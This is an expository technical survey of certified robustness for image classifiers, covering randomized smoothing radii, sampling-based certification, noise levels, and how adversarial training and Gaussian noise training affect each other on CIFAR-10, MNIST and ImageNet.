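If $A$ is the correct label, $1 - p_A$ is the noise error rate $q$, and the radius equals $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$, the distance to the boundary in the half-space model. This value only estimates the base classifier's distance to its boundary, but it is a guaranteed robust radius for the smoothed classifier, because a flat base boundary gives the smallest radius possible for a given $q$.

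Salman and colleagues derived the same radius from a Lipschitz property in 2019, as *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) recounts. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability of label $c$ under noise, then the score $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The difference between two labels' scores changes by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit, so dividing the top label's lead by $2/\sigma$ gives $R$. Smoothing is also a margin certificate whose Lipschitz constant comes from the noise instead of the network's layers.

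No proof that uses only $p_A$ and $p_B$ can give a larger radius, because the half-space classifier changes its prediction just beyond $R$. The true radius of a particular smoothed classifier can still be much larger. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with $\sigma = 1$, where $h$ returns $-1$ between $-t$ and $t$ and $+1$ everywhere else. If $t = 0.61$, 54% of noisy copies of the point 0 get the label $+1$, which certifies a radius of 0.1. Moving away from 0 only makes $+1$ more common, so $g$ returns $+1$ everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

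### The earlier radii

The idea came from data privacy. A computation is differentially private if a small change to its input barely changes the probabilities of its outputs. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that the same property protects a prediction against small changes to an image. Cohen and colleagues credit them with the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, although the radii it certified were much smaller than the theorem above allows.

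In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) obtained larger radii by using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At $\sigma = 0.5$ with two labels, their formula gives a radius of 0.52 for $p_A = 0.9$ and 0.95 for $p_A = 0.99$, about a fifth less than the best possible values of 0.64 and 1.16.

### From noisy copies to a radius

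For a neural network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and select the most common label.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ from the count, with a failure probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound for $p_A$. Otherwise, abstain.

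The second step uses fresh copies because the winner among the first 100 may lead partly by luck, so counting those copies again would tend to overstate $p_A$. If the first step selects the wrong label, that label will almost always get less than half of the answers in the second step, and the procedure abstains.

Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the selected label. The lower bound on $p_A$ is then 98.9%, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is 1.145, slightly below the 1.163 it would be if the bound were exactly 99%. If 990 of 1,000 copies got the label instead, the bound would be 97.6% and the radius about 0.99.

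The procedure uses $1 - p_A$ in place of $p_B$, as if all the other answers went to a single label. When they are spread over several labels, the resulting radius can be much smaller than the one from the full formula. For $p_A = 0.6$, $p_B = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, while the procedure gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found that one runner-up usually gets most of the remaining answers, so the reduction is typically smaller.

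Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the bound on $p_A$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the failure probability. The largest radius the procedure can report is therefore

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

For $n = 100{,}000$ noisy copies and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the largest certifiable radius is about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 at $\sigma = 0.5$. This limit applies even to a classifier that returns the same label for every input, whose true radius is infinite. Raising the limit to $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies.

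Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Cohen and colleagues also give a formula that bounds how much false certificates inflate certified accuracy over a whole test set. For 10,000 images, the bound is about 0.2 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence.

Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a 2018 graphics card, so certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. Predicting a label without a radius requires far fewer noisy copies of each image. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds per image on ImageNet and was correct on 65% of images. The classifier abstained on 12% because the top label's lead could have been due to chance. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

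An attacker can cause these abstentions. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius cannot change the most common label, but it can shrink that label's lead until a vote over a limited number of noisy copies is inconclusive and the system abstains.

### The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier

The classifier $h$ in the earlier example is correct everywhere except inside a ball of radius 0.01, centred 0.05 from the image. At $\sigma = 0.1$, all 100,000 noisy copies of the image would get the right label, so the procedure would certify a radius of 0.38 for $g$, even though $h$ makes an error 0.04 away. This is possible because $g$ never relies on $h$'s answer at a single point. If an attacker moves the image into the ball, $h$ misclassifies it, but almost all noisy copies of the moved image land outside the ball, so $g$ still classifies it correctly.

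A certificate for the base classifier may not hold for the smoothed one either. The two-class classifier with score $0.5 - \|x' - x\|$ has a certified radius of 0.5 but misclassifies almost every noisy copy of $x$ at $\sigma = 0.1$, so its smoothed version misclassifies $x$. Two-class linear classifiers are an exception. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves all their predictions unchanged and that the certified radius, computed with exact probabilities, equals the distance to the decision boundary.

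A guarantee therefore requires adding noise every time the classifier is used, not only during training or testing. Li and colleagues stress this requirement for their own guarantee. They also note that other researchers had proposed making networks robust to Gaussian noise as a defence against attacks, and that later work found this ineffective.

Suppose a developer measures 99% accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$ and reports adversarial robustness out to 1.16. If the deployed system classifies each image once, without noise, the measurement guarantees no radius at all. If the system takes a vote over noisy copies, a guarantee exists, but each image's radius depends on its own error rate and not on the average. The theorem certifies a correct answer at radius $r$ when the image's noise error rate satisfies

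$$q(x) \leq \Phi(-r/\sigma).$$

Sampling error aside, certified accuracy under smoothing is the share of images that meet this tolerance, so it is a form of probabilistic robustness. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the tolerance is 16% for radius 0.5 and 2.3% for radius 1. If the average error rate is 1%, at most about 6% of images can have an error rate above 16%, because any more would raise the average above 1%. The smoothed classifier is therefore certifiably correct on at least about 94% of images at radius 0.5. By the same argument, it is certifiably correct on at least 56% at radius 1, but there is no guarantee for any image beyond radius 1.16.

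### Choosing the noise level

A larger $\sigma$ raises the radius for a given $p_A$, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate 110-layer base network for each $\sigma$, adding noise of that level to the training images. On CIFAR-10, they certified the following percentages of test images:

| σ | Largest possible radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
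|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.8 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit of $3.8\sigma$. No single noise level is best at every radius, so $\sigma$ should depend on the size of attack that matters.

The input dimension does not appear in the formula for $R$, but larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels shrinks a 224 by 224 photograph to 56 by 56 and divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so $\sigma = 0.5$ becomes $\sigma = 0.125$. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, Cohen and colleagues reached 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at radius 1.

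The base classifier can be any classifier, including one that removes the noise before classifying the image. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues did this by placing a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that on ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, this combination has a clean accuracy of 74.4% and certifies 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1. LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter network with a known Lipschitz constant, certified 22.4% at radius 1. LipNeXt needs only one run per certificate and has no sampling error, whereas the smoothed classifier needed 10,000 runs per image and each of its certificates has a 0.1% chance of being false.

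### Other norms and uneven noise

Smoothing is much weaker against an attacker who may change every pixel value by a small amount. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists the certified limit on the largest change to any pixel value as $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)/\sqrt{d}$ for Gaussian noise. This is the Euclidean radius divided by $\sqrt{d}$, the same conversion as for a margin certificate.

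A Euclidean radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 0.021 per value on CIFAR-10, or about five brightness steps. On a 224 by 224 photograph, where $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, the same radius covers changes of only up to 0.003 per value, less than one step. Covering eight steps per value on such a photograph requires a radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require a $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

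Another noise distribution in the same list has density proportional to $\exp(-\max_i |z_i|/\lambda)$ and certifies against attacks that change each value by less than $\lambda \ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}$. This formula does not contain $d$, but the largest component of the noise is typically about $d\lambda$. To match the per-value standard deviation of Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ must be about 0.0003. At $p_A = 0.99$ the certified change is then only 0.0011, about one-nineteenth of the Gaussian limit. For attacks measured by the sum of absolute changes, Gaussian noise certifies the full $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, since that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length.

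Hong and colleagues also allow a different noise level for each input value. If value $i$ has noise of standard deviation $s_i$, the certificate for two labels covers every perturbation with

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{s_i}\right)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Dividing each value by its $s_i$ makes the noise isotropic again, so the original proof applies. The certified region extends further along the values with more noise. The Euclidean certificate is the largest ball inside this region, and its radius is $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ times the smallest $s_i$.

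### Noise levels that depend on the image

The best $\sigma$ varies from image to image, but choosing it separately for each image can invalidate the certificate. If a perturbation changes the chosen $\sigma$, the noisy copies of the original and perturbed images come from Gaussians of different widths, and the theorem applies only when the widths are the same.

Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if $\sigma$ stays constant near the image. Their system first uses a smoothed "variance estimator" to select $\sigma$ from a short list and certify a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the selected $\sigma$ cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then uses that $\sigma$ to predict the label, with its own certified radius $R_c$. Together, the two certificates guarantee that no perturbation shorter than $\min(R_\sigma, R_c)$ changes the label. Sun and colleagues keep the sum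 of the two certificates' failure probabilities at 0.1%. They have also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The fixed-noise rows use Carlini and colleagues' method without further training. Multiscale is an earlier method with image-dependent noise.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2.0 |
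|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except zero. Against fixed noise, the gain is narrower than Sun and colleagues' summary suggests. A fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 is 2 to 4 points better up to radius 1.25, and dual smoothing overtakes it only near radius 1.6, about the largest that 10,000 copies can certify at that noise level. On ImageNet, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every tested radius up to 1.5. At radius 2, dual smoothing certifies 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for a fixed $\sigma$ of 1.0 and 25.2% for Multiscale.

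The method is therefore most useful when one system must cover both small and large radii. It takes 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing with the same number of copies per vote.

### Cheaper certificates

Thousands of runs per image are too many for most deployed systems. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with calculations on the label probabilities. They report that this reduces the computation per image almost tenfold, with speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, and keeps formal guarantees without training on noisy images. The radius from any such method is a certificate only if the proof also covers the approximation error.

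Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save more computation by weakening the guarantee. Their method, ProxC, runs the full smoothing procedure on a few hundred unlabelled images to find the ones it cannot certify at a chosen radius. It then sets a threshold on the classifier's score that noisy copies of those images rarely exceed. ProxC approves a new image if the score on a single noisy copy is above the threshold. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies.

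The guarantee is that on average at most 5% of inputs are approved despite a changed label, whatever perturbation within the radius an attacker chooses. The average is over images, noise and possible calibration sets, so the guarantee does not apply to each image or class separately. In ordinary smoothing, the 0.1% failure probability does apply to each image. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. At radius 0.5, ProxC approved 29% of ImageNet images with a 50-layer network, so the guarantee alone would allow about one approval in six to be false. In fact, ProxC approved only 0.26% of images without a full certificate.

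| Radius on ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Certified accuracy, ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 41.7 |
| 0.50 | 47.6 | 28.0 |

At radius 0.14, the certification step takes one run instead of 1,950. The vote for the label takes another 50 runs in both cases, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51.

The accuracy gap widens with the radius because an attacker can also push the score up. To keep the false approval rate below 5% under attack, calibration has to keep it below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - r/\sigma)$ on clean images. At $\sigma = 0.5$, this limit is 2.7% for radius 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. With 500 calibration images, the method cannot establish a rate below 1 in 501, or 0.2%, so it cannot guarantee the 5% limit at radius 0.75. A variant that draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image can, and it still needs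 only one run to certify each test image.

ProxC can also be run first, with the full procedure run only on the images it rejects. At radius 0.14, this takes 829 runs per image on average and approves 72.4% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. The extra 2.3 percentage points come from images that the full procedure would not have certified.

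## How training for one kind of robustness affects the other

Smoothing certifies few images unless the base classifier is already accurate on noisy images. Lin and colleagues compared earlier smoothing methods against attacks measured by the sum of absolute changes. Without training on noisy images, all the methods certified fewer than 15% of CIFAR-10 images and fewer than 7% of ImageNet images. Even without smoothing, noise training affects a network's robustness to attacks, and adversarial training affects its robustness to noise. Experiments since 2019 have measured both effects, but their results seem to conflict.

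### The two training objectives

Noise training, often called Gaussian data augmentation, adds fresh noise to the training images and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[\mathrm{loss}(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

Adversarial training replaces noise training's average loss over Gaussian perturbations with the highest loss in a ball of radius $r$ around each input. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that Gaussian noise lies close to a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so noise training controls the average loss near that sphere but guarantees nothing inside it. Adversarial training often uses a far smaller ball, but it minimizes the loss at the worst point in that ball, however rare that point is.

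For small perturbations, a Taylor expansion shows what each objective penalises. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H), \qquad \max_{\|\delta\| \leq r} \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x) + r\,\|g\|.$$

Gaussian noise is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one, so the gradient term in the loss averages to zero. Take a two-class linear classifier whose score difference changes by 1 per unit of distance, and an image that it labels correctly with 90% probability. The cross-entropy loss is 0.1054. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ raises the average loss to 0.1058, while the worst perturbation of length 0.1 raises the loss to 0.1158. The noise vector is about 55 times as long as that perturbation,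 but the increase in loss it causes is, on average, 1/23 as large.

Both methods therefore discourage large gradients, but to very different degrees. Kireev and colleagues note that for small enough $\sigma$ and $r$, both are equivalent to penalising the gradient directly. Such a penalty helped only a little when they tried it on its own, so the equivalence cannot explain the two methods' gains at the perturbation sizes used in practice.

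### Noise, blur, fog and contrast on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested both kinds of training on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. Their average covers 15 corruptions and excludes Gaussian noise, because some of the networks had trained on it. For noise training, they drew a new $\sigma$ for each image, between 0 and a stated maximum. The adversarially trained network came from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who had trained it against changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the severities.

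| Training | All 15 | Speckle noise | Shot noise | Glass blur | Motion blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 62.8 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 81.2 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 19 points on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels, although the network had never trained on random noise. Noise training raised it by 9 points more. Adversarial training was better than noise training on every kind of blur. Noise training also moderately improved accuracy under PGD attacks, though less than adversarial training did.

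Fog and reduced contrast are the exceptions. At the highest severity of contrast reduction, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% after adversarial training and 19.4% after noise training. Guessing would give 10%. For the most severe fog, the accuracies were 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0%, in the same order.

Ford and colleagues do not explain these losses. One plausible cause is that lowering the contrast shrinks the differences between images. Halving every pixel's distance from the average brightness, for example, leaves two photographs of different classes half as far apart. A network that has learned to ignore small changes may then ignore these reduced differences too. Training with stronger noise, with $\sigma$ up to 0.4, lowered average accuracy on reduced contrast to 41.5%, which fits this explanation. It also lowered the average over all corruptions to 74.7%, below that of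 the ordinary network, and accuracy on speckle noise to 84.6%, so more training noise is not always better even for other kinds of noise.

Networks trained on noise still make errors under that same noise. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy at $\sigma = 0.15$ was only 77.5%. On ImageNet, a network trained at $\sigma = 0.4$ labelled 78.3% of noisy training images correctly but only 65.2% of noisy test images.

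### The MNIST exception

Ford and colleagues compared Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) with an ordinary one, and found that adversarial training had made the network less robust to noise.

| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9 | 78.2 |
| Pepper noise (random pixels turned black) | 81.4 | 27.5 |
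| Gaussian noise limited to the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3 | 47.1 |
| Random smooth displacement of the pixels | 89.5 | 93.2 |

Other researchers had observed that a network can resist small changes to MNIST pixels by thresholding them, and that this network seems to do so. Most pixels in a digit are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). If an attacker can change each value by at most 0.3, black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white pixels stay at or above 0.7, so rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes the perturbation. The remaining layers then receive the original digit and don't need to be robust themselves.

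Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ has a typical length of $0.3\sqrt{784} = 8.4$, the same as the longest perturbation in this example, but it is distributed differently. At each pixel, the noise exceeds 0.5 in the harmful direction with probability $\Phi(-0.5/0.3)$, or 4.8%, so it flips about 37 of the 784 pixels. Rounding turns each flip into a full-strength dot or hole, and the later layers were not trained on these. Pepper noise turns white pixels fully black, which rounding cannot undo.

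A network that thresholds its input has a steep step along every pixel direction, so no single flat surface describes its boundary and the half-space model fails. Thresholding works on MNIST, but it would destroy much of the picture in CIFAR-10 photographs, which contain many intermediate brightness values. This is why results on digits are weak evidence about photographs. Ford and colleagues conclude that a defence can overfit to the perturbation measure used in training, and they recommend testing it on other kinds of change.

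### Noise as a check on defences

Many published defences appeared to work because of gradient masking, which hides errors from gradient-based attacks without removing them. Random noise doesn't use gradients, so measuring accuracy under noise is a simple check for gradient masking.

Ford and colleagues found that several ImageNet defences did not improve robustness to noise. These defences reduced the number of brightness levels, compressed the image as a JPEG, displaced pixels, smoothed or denoised the image, or resized and padded it at random. Testing them on a few thousand noisy images would have exposed the problem before publication. Ford and colleagues also reported that researchers had published hundreds of papers on defences since the discovery of adversarial examples, but that a third party had confirmed the robustness figures of only one defence, the adversarial training of Madry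 and colleagues.

A defence can fail this check and still resist the attacks it was designed for. Madry and colleagues' MNIST network lost 19 points under Gaussian noise but resisted the per-pixel changes it had trained against. A defence can also pass without offering much protection, because training on noise improves a network's performance greatly in noise but only moderately under attack. Failing the check is therefore a good reason to look for hidden gradients with a stronger attack, but passing it is not evidence that the distance to the nearest error is certified or even large.

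### Are the two properties independent?

In the same year, Laugros and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Ford and colleagues, that adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions are independent. They deliberately used a broader set of corruptions, objecting that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotation, translation or obstruction. They began with 17 corruptions and dropped quantisation and JPEG compression, which hardly affected their ordinary network. They then trained a separate network on each kind of noise and found that each withstood the other kinds almost as well as its own. The same was true of blurs, so they kept only Gaussian noise and one blur, which left ten corruptions.

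The networks were ResNet-18s trained on five animal classes, with 10,000 photographs per class. One was trained on all ten corruptions, and four others were each trained on adversarial examples from a different attack. The table shows robustness scores for the ordinary network and the one trained on examples from the PGD attack.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial (PGD) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
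| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

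The other rows contradict the claim of independence, which is based on the last row. All four adversarially trained networks scored between 0.91 and 0.96 under Gaussian noise and between 0.73 and 0.78 on reduced contrast, so the effects are large and consistent, but they happen to cancel in the average. The CIFAR-10-C results are similar, with gains on noise and blur and a loss on contrast.

The score divides by clean accuracy, so lower clean accuracy could account for part of a gain. The PGD-trained network would label fewer noisy images correctly than the ordinary network's 67% only if its clean accuracy were below 71%, compared with 83% for the ordinary network. A drop that large would be surprising for this task, but the scores alone do not rule it out.

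The change in the mean score after adversarial training depends on how the corruptions are weighted. If noise made up three fifteenths of the weight and blur four fifteenths, as in ImageNet-C, and the other eight corruptions shared the rest equally, the mean would rise from 0.83 to 0.88. With all ten corruptions weighted equally, including one noise and one blur, there is no gain. Neither average is correct for every use, because a camera with a noisy sensor and one that is often knocked out of position call for different weights.

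The evidence for independence is better in the other direction. The network trained on all ten corruptions had a mean corruption score of 0.97, but it scored only 0.01 under PGD, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.42 for the PGD-trained one. Scores this low may not show an improvement. The attacks changed each value by seven brightness steps on average, so a network whose nearest errors moved from 0.2 to 0.6 away would still fail on nearly every image. The attacks that Laugros and colleagues built on a different network were weak enough to avoid this problem. Under the PGD version of these, the ordinary network and the one trained on corruptions both scored 0.73. Training on this mix of corruptions thus gave no visible protection. Training on Gaussian noise alone still might, because noise was only one of the ten corruptions.

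### The size of the training perturbation

Several later studies reported that adversarial training reduced accuracy on corrupted images, or at least did not improve it. Kireev and colleagues traced much of this to the training radius, which limits how much each pixel value can change. Researchers in those studies had tested networks that others had trained for adversarial robustness, usually with a radius of 8/255, without adjusting the radius for corruptions.

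They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii and averaged their accuracy over 15 corruptions, this time including Gaussian noise. Accuracy was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at a radius of 1/255, and 73.8% at 8/255. Adversarial training therefore raises corruption accuracy by 8 points or lowers it slightly, depending on the radius. Their explanation is that a large radius lowers accuracy on clean photographs, and a network that misclassifies more clean photographs also misclassifies more corrupted ones.

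Training with a limit of one brightness step helps against corruptions that change an image far more, even though a perturbation within this limit has a Euclidean length of at most 0.22. Kireev and colleagues got slightly better results, 83.4%, with a Euclidean radius of 0.1, about a tenth of the typical length of the corruptions. The half-space model may explain the benchmark's noise results. In this model, if training increases the boundary's distance from an image from 0.1 to 0.2, the error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ falls from 16% to 2.3%. The increase does not protect against longer chosen perturbations, so an attacker allowed a length of 0.3 would still succeed.

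The radius does not explain all the variation in results. Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 gained nearly 5 points in the comparison by Ford and colleagues but lost about 1 point in the one by Kireev and colleagues, who attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. The two averages also cover slightly different corruptions.

### Overfitting to one noise level

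Noise training can cause a similar problem. If every training image has noise with $\sigma = 0.05$, nearly all the training inputs lie between 2.7 and 2.8 away from their originals. The network is never trained on clean images or images with half as much noise. Kireev and colleagues measured the average loss of such a network on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below $\sigma = 0.05$ and rose at both lower and higher noise levels. They call the higher loss at lower noise levels σ-overfitting. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.1 did not cause it.

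Adding noise to only half of the images in each training batch largely solved the problem. Corruption accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. The clean images may not account for the whole gain, because Kireev and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ separately for each method. Among the networks whose loss they plotted, the one trained with half-noisy batches used $\sigma = 0.1$ and the one trained with fully noisy batches used 0.05. This is a fair comparison of two well-tuned methods, but it changes both the share of noisy images and the noise level.

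Drawing $\sigma$ at random from a range, as Ford and colleagues did, also exposes the network to weaker noise. Their average of 81.2% can't be compared with the 85.0% because the networks and corruptions differ. The benchmark also favours noise training because it includes Gaussian noise and similar types of noise, so Kireev and colleagues present their noise-trained networks as an illustration, not as competitors. In their comparison, adversarial training does better than noise training when noise is added to every training image, but worse when it is added to only half of them.

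### Datasets and norms

Adversarial training helps much less on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and again chose the best radius or noise level for each method.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
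| Adversarial, limit per pixel value | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Noise on all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Noise on half of the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |

Adversarial training raises corruption accuracy by 8 or 9 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than 1 point on ImageNet-100, so a researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have much more reason to recommend it than one who tested only on ImageNet-100. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to every training image lowers corruption accuracy, while adding it to half of them raises corruption accuracy by nearly 8 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by about 3.

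The earlier ImageNet experiment by Ford and colleagues agrees with the better of the two noise results. Training with $\sigma$ up to 0.4 raised average corruption accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%, with the corruptions applied in memory. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell there too, from 60.0% to 54.0% and from 45.2% to 39.0% respectively. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, from 75.9% to 74.2%, even though the noise was far stronger than most CIFAR-10 networks can handle.

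The choice of norm matters more in direct attacks than in the table above. Lai and colleagues trained a block reflector network for Euclidean certificates on CIFAR-10, then attacked it with perturbations limited per pixel value. They compared it with STAPS and SABR, two methods designed for that kind of limit. At 2/255, the block reflector network labelled 68.8% of images correctly, compared with 65.9% for STAPS. At 8/255, it labelled 21.0% correctly, compared with 35.7% for SABR. A perturbation of 2/255 per value has a Euclidean length of at most 0.43, close to the radii that the block reflector network can certify, while at 8/255 the length can reach 1.74. Whether the network is more robust than the other methods therefore depends on the radius, even without added noise. SABR's higher accuracy under attack at 8/255 also comes with lower accuracy on clean images, 52.0% compared with 81.6%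 for the block reflector network.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant under noise

A network with $L = 1$ should do well in noise if its margins stay large when noise is added. Certifying an image at radius 0.42 requires a clean margin of about 0.6. If the median margin of the image's noisy copies is also 0.6, the median-margin bound limits the error rate to about one in 90,000 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and to about 4.5% at $\sigma = 0.25$. Finding out whether the margins stay that large requires testing the network on noisy images.

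*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) comes close to such a test. It trains LiResNet, a Lipschitz-constrained network, on CIFAR-10 with noise at $\sigma = 0.5$, smooths it with lighter noise at $\sigma = 0.12$, and compares its certified accuracy with its accuracy under a Euclidean PGD attack. The usual smoothing certificate leaves a gap between the two. A certificate that also uses the network's Lipschitz constant narrows the gap, which suggests that the usual certificate understates the smoothed classifier's robustness and that this accounts for part of the gap. The experiment does not separate the effect of noise training from that of the Lipschitz constraint, since the network has both. A cleaner design would train the same constrained network with and without noise, and report its error rate at several values of $\sigma$ alongside its certified accuracy.

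### Noise during training and use

Two studies from June 2026 keep adding noise when the network classifies an image, so an attacker cannot predict the exact input. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, a bilateral filter (which smooths an image while preserving its edges), or both. The table gives accuracy in percent. The per-value attacks can change each pixel value by up to 0.03, about 8/255, and the Euclidean attack can change the whole image by a distance of up to 0.51.

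| Preprocessing | Clean | Per-value attack | Attack that averages over the noise | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 | 49.6 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 | 58.5 |

Noise raised accuracy under the per-value attack from almost nothing to 25.5%. When the attack averaged its gradients over many draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 12.0%. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from the noise making the attack's gradients unreliable. The remaining 12 points are more likely to be real, although a better attack could still lower them. The ordinary network's clean accuracy of 74.5% is also low for CIFAR-10, where standard networks reach 95%, so these results may not hold for stronger classifiers.

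On a set of ten ImageNet classes, with attacks half the size, the result was more favourable. Noise raised accuracy from 10.9% to 38.2% under the ordinary attack and from 11.5% to 36.1% under the averaging attack. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.9% to 87.4%.

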